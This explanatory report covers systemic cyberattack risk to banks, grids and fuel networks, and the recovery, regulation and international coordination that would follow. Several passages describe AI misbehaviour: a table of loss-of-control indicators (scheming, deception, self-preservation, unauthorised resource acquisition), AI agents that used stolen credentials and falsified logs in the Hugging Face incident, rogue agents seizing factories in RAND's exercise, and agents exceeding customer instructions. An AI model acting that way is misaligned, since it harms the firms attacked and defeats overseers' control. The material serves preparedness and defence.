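Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Even a reserve that large may not prevent shortages when a pipeline stops for less than a week, because much of it may be crude oil, which drivers can't use, or may be at the wrong end of the pipeline. In the scenario, petrol and diesel stored near customers would help more than a larger reserve elsewhere.

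A stock that covered both Colonial's shutdown and the panic buying in the earlier example would have to equal five days of normal consumption. If the region uses 500,000 barrels a day, that is 2.5 million barrels. At $100 a barrel and 6% interest, the money tied up costs

2,500,000 × $100 × 0.06 = $15 million a year

before the cost of tanks and of replacing petrol as it ages. If drivers trust the stock, they may not panic, and half of it would be enough. The reserve fails if the lorries that deliver it can't fill up, or if its own pumps and payment systems depend on the network under attack.

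Households can keep cash as a similar reserve. The ECB wants banks and authorities to tell customers to keep enough of it in case their bank is affected. This advice should come before an attack, because giving it during one could start the bank run it was meant to make less likely.

### Rebuilding on clean machines

Bare-metal recovery means rebuilding systems without using anything an intruder could have altered. An organisation needs copies of its data and programs kept off the main network, spare computers, and a record of the order in which to start everything. The system that checks logins usually comes first because most others depend on it.

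NotPetya nearly destroyed Maersk's login system. The company had backups of most individual servers, but its login servers backed each other up, and the malware wiped almost all of them. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, one in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Skilled staff helped Maersk recover in ten days, but the recovery also depended on luck, which companies should not rely on in their plans.

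Copying 500 terabytes of data over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second takes at least 4.6 days. A trading firm that has loans to renew each morning should therefore first restore the records its lenders need to see.

A realistic test would go like this:

1. Choose one service, such as card payments, and forbid staff to use any existing computer, login or stored password.
2. Give them empty machines, the disconnected copies and printed instructions.
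3. Measure the time until the service can handle a normal day's work, which may be much longer than the time until it starts.
4. Compare the restored records with copies that customers and other banks hold, and count the differences.

A restoration test is more useful if the person who knows the system best is absent. Buch also recommended rehearsing very fast attacks, destructive malware and the loss of a cloud supplier. Few tests include an intruder who returns after the restoration, although such a return made the long case so expensive.

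Some US banks back up customer account data every night in a standard format under the Sheltered Harbor scheme. The copies are separate from the bank's own systems, so another institution could use them to give customers access to their money. This limits the damage if a bank's computers stay down, but it is less useful if an intruder alters accounts for weeks before anyone notices, because the nightly copies would contain the false entries.

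The largest US banks have planned how to protect accounts and keep operating after a major AI-related attack, according to Antena 3, which relays a report by Axios. It is unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that affects banks and AI companies together. Banks are also worried about customers who give their passwords to AI agents, some of which appear to have acted beyond their instructions. If an agent misused a customer's account, the bank would need to cancel the login and reverse payments quickly. Clean machines would not help, because the bank's computers would be working properly and the agent's login would be valid.

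### What the rules require

In the four-country scenario, the victims could fall under four different sets of rules.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties before an attack | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, trading firms, payment institutions and other financial companies | Manage technology risks, test defences, keep a register of technology suppliers, and restore backups on systems separate from the originals | Energy companies |
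| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large organisations in energy, transport, health, water and other sectors | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for backups and recovery | Uniform enforcement, because each country applies it through national law |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Technology suppliers that the Treasury designates | Map dependencies, test resilience and tell regulators about serious incidents | Any supplier the Treasury has not designated |
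| North American grid standards (NERC CIP) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Restrict access to control systems, and write and test recovery plans | Pipelines and most local distribution networks |

The gap in the last row matters because the Ukrainian companies that attackers disrupted in 2015 were local distributors. DORA and the UK regime come closest to addressing common-cause failure, since both let supervisors examine a supplier that many financial firms share. None of the four requires a bank and its electricity company to test for a failure that affects both.

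AFME, which lobbies for banks in European financial markets, wants the ECB to use its influence over shared suppliers and work with governments to get energy, telecoms, water and transport companies to fix their security flaws. This would benefit AFME's members, who would not pay for the repairs, but it would also address the weakness in the rules.

Software makers have had fewer obligations than software users. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to handle flaws throughout a product's life, but the ESRB notes that the act does not fully apply until December 2027.

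### The ECB's letter and its deadline

In June 2026, the ESRB raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It published its warning on 7 July, the day Buch wrote to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. She gave them until 31 October to submit plans to patch faster, improve monitoring, check suppliers, replace old systems and strengthen recovery. To give them time, the ECB delayed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months.

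British and American officials were less prescriptive. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts." By late November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI agents had made cyber risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and that recent incidents showed how hard agents are to control.

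InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reported that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply. Supervisors were to discuss each bank's plan with it, compare the plans and share their conclusions with the banks.

The ECB's annual review, published on 19 November, less than three weeks after the deadline, found weaknesses in cybersecurity, supplier management or technology controls at 92% of banks. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. These results probably reflect little of the new plans, since most of the review must have taken place before the banks submitted them, but they show how much the plans have to fix.

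The ECB's response to those weaknesses was modest. It issued about half as many new corrective measures as the year before, and only 12% of them concerned operational risk, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). For 2027 to 2029, it promised on-site inspections, simulated attacks under DORA and more analysis of AI threats. A bank that submitted a good plan in October may therefore wait a year or more before anyone tests it.

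### Why firms spend too little

Suppose the payment processor could spend $5 million a year on a better recovery system, which would cut the yearly chance of a long outage from 4% to 2%. An outage would cost the processor $100 million and its customers $400 million, the same ratio as in the NotPetya study. The system would then save

- the processor 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million a year
- everyone together 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year

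The system is worth twice its cost, but the processor would lose $3 million a year by buying it. If the processor had to pay customers $150 million in compensation after an outage, its saving would rise to $5 million a year, enough to break even. A rule requiring the system would also get it installed, as long as someone checks compliance.

Competition makes the problem worse, since customers can see a processor's fees but not the quality of its backups. Bruce Schneier said after the CrowdStrike outage that companies had sacrificed resilience for efficiency. Smaller firms also face costs that don't shrink with their size, such as hiring a specialist to watch the network at night. The ESRB warns that the weakest firm can affect the stability of the whole system.

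Governments can underinvest too. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which proposed in the spring to cut the agency's programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones. Robert Lee of Dragos said that defenders of infrastructure could win but would not.

### Ranking measures by loss avoided

An assessor can compare measures with the formula

value for money = yearly chance of an attack × loss avoided ÷ yearly cost

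This example uses the long case, in which the invented country loses $49.3 billion in output, and assumes a 1% chance of such an attack each year. The costs and effects in the table are also invented.

| Measure | Effect | Yearly cost | Value per dollar if bought alone | Value per dollar if bought after those above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested bare-metal recovery | Full disruption lasts 15 days instead of 30 | $40 million | $3.10 | $3.10 |
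| Segmentation | A fifth less output lost each day | $60 million | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| Second payment supplier | A tenth less output lost each day | $70 million | $0.70 | $0.40 |

The figures in the last column are lower because the measures overlap. Faster recovery reduces the damage from an attack, which leaves less for segmentation to prevent. The assessor should therefore choose the best measure, recalculate what the others would save, and repeat until the next one would save less than it costs.

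Nobody knows the probability of an attack, but the ranking of the measures does not depend on it. Doubling it to 2% doubles the value of every measure, so their order stays the same. The probability can still affect how many measures are worth buying. At 2%, the second payment supplier is worth $1.40 per dollar spent by itself but only about 85 cents once the other two measures are in place, so the country still should not buy it.

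When ranking measures, the assessor should rate those that also help in accidents more highly. Spare parts, fuel stocks and manual controls are useful after any storm, whereas a one-way gateway does little. The assessor should also subtract the harm a measure may cause, such as outages from untested patches, since both adjustments can change the ranking.

### Signs that a backup is not independent

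Suppose a company has two payment systems, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year's attack. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If they share a component that has a 1% chance of failing and taking both down, that chance rises to about 1%, roughly 25 times as high. The company may then have paid for two systems and gotten little more protection than one would give.

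These signs should make an assessor suspicious:

- The same administrator's password opens both systems.
- Both install the same update on the same day.
- The backup copies every change immediately, including deletions and false entries.
- The second supplier rents its computers from the first, or both use the same cloud company.
- Both rely on the same AI model to detect intruders or advise staff.
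- Both generators expect diesel from the same depot, or both recovery plans name the same repair crew.
- Nobody has run the backup at full load with the main system switched off.

The last sign is the easiest to check and perhaps the most informative, because switching off the main system can reveal links that nobody had listed. If a company is afraid to try this at a quiet time, it should not count on the backup during an attack.

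## Limiting the spread while an attack is under way

At first, each of the four victims in the scenario sees only its own outage and may start repairs without knowing that the outage is part of a campaign. Somebody has to recognise the campaign, then decide what to disconnect, which services to protect and what to restart first. Governments also have to tell the public and each other what is happening, often before they are sure.

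### Recognising that separate failures are one campaign

Simultaneous failures are weak evidence of a common attacker. Suppose 1,000 large companies each have one serious outage a year, at random. On average, 2.7 will fail each day, and four or more will fail on about 29% of days. Officials notice four companies because they failed, so the 29% figure is the relevant one. The chance of four particular companies failing on the same day is about 1 in 49 million, but that figure would apply only if officials had named the companies in advance.

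Better evidence comes from the victims' own systems, such as the same stolen login or connections to the same outside server, but someone has to compare what each victim finds. Under DORA, an EU financial firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of noticing it. Under NIS2, an energy company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. These reports may go to different authorities, so if the attack starts on Tuesday morning, it may be Wednesday before anyone has both. Companies could save most of that day by telephoning their national cyber agency as soon as they suspect an intruder.

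### Warning signs at the AI company

The company running the AI system may be able to recognise the campaign before any victim does, because it can check what its model has been doing. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of a system.

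| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Leads people to believe something false, by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
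| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond its limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an unintended goal that succeeded in training but does harm in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour during use |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful indicator during an attack, because logins and permission changes leave records. Staff would have to infer scheming from less direct evidence.

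The report also sets out warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, when controls have failed and the harm is widespread. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale, but level 4, which includes concealment and measurable harm, seems more appropriate than level 1. The agents used stolen credentials against a real company and, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and although OpenAI was running a test, it was no longer controlled once it reached another company's servers.

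A warning level is useful only if it leads someone to act. In the RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. To improve detection, they recommend a shared definition of loss of control, more reliable tests, and more information sharing, including on who is using large amounts of computing power. They also want developers to rehearse their escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns.

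They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A good threshold would therefore be an event that staff can recognise within minutes, such as a model logging in to another company's network without permission. This threshold would not help with an open-weight model running on a stranger's computers, because the developer would have no logs to check.

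### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025, the US research organisation RAND rehearsed the decisions that American leaders might face if AI agents attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in the spring. Each lasted two hours and had a different group of 11 to 14 people. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had only one official among its 12 members, while all 11 members of the fourth were officials. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

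In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, affecting self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

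In all four runs, participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for military moves to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

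Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Some suggested asking civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, but others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Ideas for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

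Participants also found that they lacked much of what they needed:

- a quick way to analyse an AI system and trace its origin
- a way to shut down selected machines, working with the companies that make and run them
- a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, beyond the government's broad list of critical sectors
- communications that the AI could not have compromised
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
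- a response plan, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

The exercise shows what the participants wanted but not whether it would have worked. The scenario is also far more severe than the four-country one. It is plausible that identifying the attacker would take a week, given how long OpenAI took after the Hugging Face attack. But the participants were told definitively who was responsible, and real officials might still have only a probable answer by then.

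### Mistaking a rogue AI for a state

A rogue AI could run on rented computers in one country, use logins stolen in another and be based on a model from a third, so tracing the connections may identify the wrong culprit. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that country A is attacking them, and then trace the attack to servers in A. If A's hackers would use such servers 50% of the time, and any other attacker would rent them 40% of the time, the chance that A is responsible rises only to 65%.

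Officials have made this kind of mistake before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence.

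Retaliating against the wrong country would not stop a rogue AI and would make that country less likely to help. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how China or the United States could assure the other that AI agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

The argument for responding quickly is that rivals may take advantage of a country in crisis. RAND's participants worried about this and asked for ways to deter it. But a government can put its forces on alert without accusing anyone, and companies can disconnect and repair systems before they know who attacked. Retaliation requires the most certainty, so it should come last. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report a suggestion from a Canadian workshop in March 2025 that countries consider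 agreeing on predictable, proportionate forms of retaliation to reduce the risk of sudden escalation.

### Deciding what to disconnect

Disconnecting a system can stop an intruder from spreading, but it also cuts off everyone who needs the system. In October 2022, a hacker got into a test system at Supeo, a software supplier to Danish railways. Supeo shut down its servers as a precaution. Train drivers then lost an app that gave them speed limits and details of track work. Trains run by DSB, the country's largest operator, stopped for several hours, even though the hacker had not tampered with them.

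In May 2021, when ransomware began locking its files, Ireland's health service took the larger precaution of switching off all its computer systems nationwide. This probably saved some systems, but hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and restoring all the servers took about four months.

An assessor can compare the cost of disconnecting with the expected cost of staying connected. Suppose cutting a payment link between two countries costs $20 million an hour, and an intruder who crossed it would do $1 billion of damage. A partial cut would block remote logins and software updates but let payments through. It would cost $2 million an hour and remove 80% of the risk. The table shows the cost of each choice plus the damage expected from the remaining risk.

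| Chance per hour that the intruder crosses | Leave the link open | Partial cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $12 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $22 million | $20 million |

The full cut is best only if the chance is above 9% an hour. Nobody will know that chance accurately during an attack, but the partial cut is the best choice or close to it in all three cases. A partial cut is possible only if engineers have already worked out which connections they can block separately.

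Cutting off a large bank is especially risky because it could leave other banks short of money, as in the simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues. Supervisors could instead let staff send the most urgent payments by a separate, checked route.

Cutting the power line to a neighbouring grid could stop an electrical cascade, but it would not stop an intruder, because malware travels over the data link beside the line. Cutting the line would also remove a source of help, such as the French power that Spain used to restart its grid in 2025. The grid operator in the scenario should therefore block outside access to its control system first and separate from its neighbours only if frequency, voltage or power flows are going out of limits.

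The AI developer faces a similar decision, because honest customers may be using the same model to defend their networks. The developer could first block the model's access to outside tools and keep a restricted version running for those customers, rather than switching it off for everyone.

### Keeping essential services running

While systems are disconnected, people still need food, water, medicine and a way to pay. Many card terminals can approve small payments without a connection and send them to the bank later. Suppose a shop pays $40 for groceries that it sells for $50. If it accepts cards offline and 2% of those payments later fail, it loses an average of $1 per sale. If it turns the customer away, it loses $10 of profit, and some of the food may spoil. Payment processors or banks could offer to cover failed payments, which would probably persuade more shops to accept cards offline.

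Diesel should go first to generators that are about to run out and that keep other services working. A telephone exchange with six hours of fuel may be a higher priority than a hospital with three days' supply, because the hospital and the repair crews both need telephones. The dependency map lists how long each site's fuel should last, but staff should call each site to check, since a tank may be half empty.

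Financial deadlines need attention before the evening. The central bank can lend to firms that are short of cash, and lenders can agree to extend overnight loans if a firm's records are still trustworthy. If the records are in doubt, deciding early to close the affected market at least gives everyone the same deadline.

### Restarting power, telephones and fuel

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because it runs their pumps, fans and controls. After a total blackout with no help from neighbours, operators need a black start, which begins with generators that require no outside electricity. It usually goes like this:

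1. A small generator, often at a hydroelectric dam, starts with power from a battery or a diesel engine.
2. Operators use it to energise a line to a larger power station. A 500 MW station that needs 25 MW to start could get it from a 60 MW dam.
3. As output rises, they reconnect customers in small groups. If a group is too large, the frequency falls and the restarted section may go dark again.
4. Once several sections are running, operators match their frequency, voltage and timing and join them together.

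The third step is harder after a long outage because heaters and refrigerators all switch on at once. A district that normally uses 10 MW might draw 20 MW at first. If 400 MW of generation is running and operators can safely add 5% of that, or 20 MW, at a time, they can reconnect only one such district instead of two.

Other services have this problem too. Grid engineers need telephones to coordinate the restart, telephone exchanges need diesel once their batteries run down, and fuel depots need electricity to load the lorries. Suppose an exchange has 24 hours of diesel and a delivery takes four hours. If the depot gets power by hour 12, the lorry arrives by hour 16. If the depot is near the end of the reconnection list and gets power at hour 30, the exchange will already have failed, leaving the engineers without telephones in the middle of the restart.

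A sensible restart order begins with black-start generators, grid control rooms and the telephone links between them. Power should go next to fuel depots, larger power stations and the equipment that sends them gas, even though this keeps many homes dark for longer. Water systems and hospitals also need power early if their generators are running low on fuel. Banks and card processors can follow, since they can do little until their customers have power and telephones.

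### When the attacker is still inside

EU rules require grid operators and the power stations in their restoration plans to have telephone or radio systems that work for at least 24 hours without outside electricity. Spain's recovery took less than 24 hours, but if an attacker had undone it near the end, a second attempt would probably have run past that time. Black-start generators may also have enough stored energy for only a few attempts.

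How likely the attacker is to return depends on how thoroughly staff remove its access. Suppose an intruder has 20 separate ways back in, such as stolen passwords and hidden programs. If staff find each one with a probability of 90%, the chance that they find them all is

0.9²⁰ = 12%

With a probability of 99%, it rises to 82%. If every failed attempt means starting again, an 18.5-hour restoration would take about 152 hours on average in the first case and 23 hours in the second. Searching for several more hours could therefore save days.

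Removing the intruder from one computer at a time may warn it and let it hide elsewhere. It is usually better to find as many footholds as possible and close them all at once, but the intruder can do more damage while staff search. If it is already opening breakers or wiping data, staff should cut it off immediately. They should plan the removal on telephones or computers outside the affected network, because the intruder may be able to read their e-mail.

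Bare-metal recovery gives operators clean machines, but connecting one to a compromised network can infect it again. A grid operator could restart one section with local controls, watch it for a few hours, and then reconnect its data links. Stopping the rogue AI itself would help more than any of these steps, provided the developer knows which copies are responsible and can reach them.

### Informing the public

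If the pipeline stops, drivers may rush to fill their tanks, as they did after the Colonial shutdown. Telling people not to worry may have little effect when they can see a queue. It would be more useful to tell them how much fuel is in local storage, when the next deliveries are due and how much each driver may buy. If the average car has a 50-litre tank that is half full, filling it takes 25 litres. A limit of 10 litres per visit would slow the rush, though drivers could still queue twice.

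During a cyberattack, the public may also receive convincing false messages. Governments should therefore give the same information through several channels, including radio, which many people in Spain and Portugal relied on in 2025 when mobile networks failed. Officials can include the time of the next update in each message, so that silence does not start rumours. They should also say what they do not know. If they name a culprit and later have to withdraw the claim, people will have less reason to believe their advice about fuel or cash.

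### Warning other governments and asking for help

Most of the international arrangements that would help in the scenario deal with one kind of damage.

| Arrangement | What it does | Has anyone tested it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework for systemic cyber incidents in finance, announced in 2024 | Financial authorities share information and coordinate their decisions | No publicly known use in a real crisis | Leaves out energy companies and AI developers |
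| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors coordinate on cyber risk | Yes, in exercises in 2019 and 2024 | Cannot order anyone to act, and covers few countries |
| International Energy Agency stock releases | Members release emergency oil together | Yes, in several real shortages since 1991 | Does not restore a pipeline or electricity |
| International convention on oil-spill cooperation, adopted in 1990 | Countries prepare for spills and help each other on request | Yes, in real spills | Aimed at spills that threaten the sea or coast |

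The 2024 G7 exercise is the closest to the financial half of the scenario, because it simulated a large cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure in all seven countries. Participants practised communicating and coordinating, which would help officials find their counterparts early in an attack. But an exercise can't show whether a government would share embarrassing information in a real crisis.

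Members of the International Energy Agency can agree quickly to release oil stocks. On 2 September 2005, four days after Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf coast, they agreed to release 60 million barrels. But a tanker from Europe takes more than a week to reach the United States, so fuel from abroad would arrive too late to help in a five-day pipeline shutdown, though it would help in one that lasted several weeks.

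Help with oil spills can be slower still. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, some foreign equipment came early, but the US government took ten weeks to announce that it would accept 22 offers of help from 12 countries and international bodies. A country in the scenario should decide on the first day which kinds of foreign help it will accept and how crews will get through customs.

A government would not learn from any of these arrangements that an attack from a rival's territory was an accident. The United States and China began to address this in September 2026. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They then agreed at a summit to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). US Treasury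 Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the wider dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that each side could use the channel to alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Before anyone can use it, each government would need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. He said the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably appoint technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the scenario, Triolo's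 trigger could lead to a warning before the pipeline stops, whereas Chan's would lead to one only afterwards.

In October, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet linked to Chinese state television, listed similar gaps: China and the United States still had to define what counts as a major risk, set a deadline for notification and decide what happens if one of them fails to report (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

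Their leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could reduce the risk of automatic retaliation, but a person can also misidentify an attacker. President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two sides scheduled more talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), and their leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

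An assessor working in December should treat the channel as untested, since neither government is known to have used or rehearsed it. The two countries also have an older military route, and their crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But either government may decline a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

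### Decisions for the first hour, day and week

The table applies these choices to the four-country scenario. The times are rough, and any immediate danger to life comes first.

| Time | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Switch to telephones or radios outside the affected network. Block remote logins and updates. Put dangerous equipment under local control. Call the national cyber agency. If the AI developer finds unauthorised logins by its model, it blocks the model's outside access. | Ask whether other companies have seen the same logins or server addresses. Find out which essential services will run out of power or fuel first. |
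| First day | Decide hour by hour whether a full disconnection is worth its cost. Accept small card payments offline. Check which records lenders can trust. Start listing every way the intruder could return. | Call counterparts abroad, including rivals, before naming a culprit. Lend to sound firms before overnight loans fall due. Limit fuel purchases, and announce when the next update will come. |
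| First week | Close the intruder's known routes together. Restart in isolated sections and reconnect data links after checking them. Compare restored records with other firms' copies. | Keep fuel and telephones supplied during the restart. Request oil stocks if the shortage could last for weeks. Review the evidence on who attacked before considering retaliation. |
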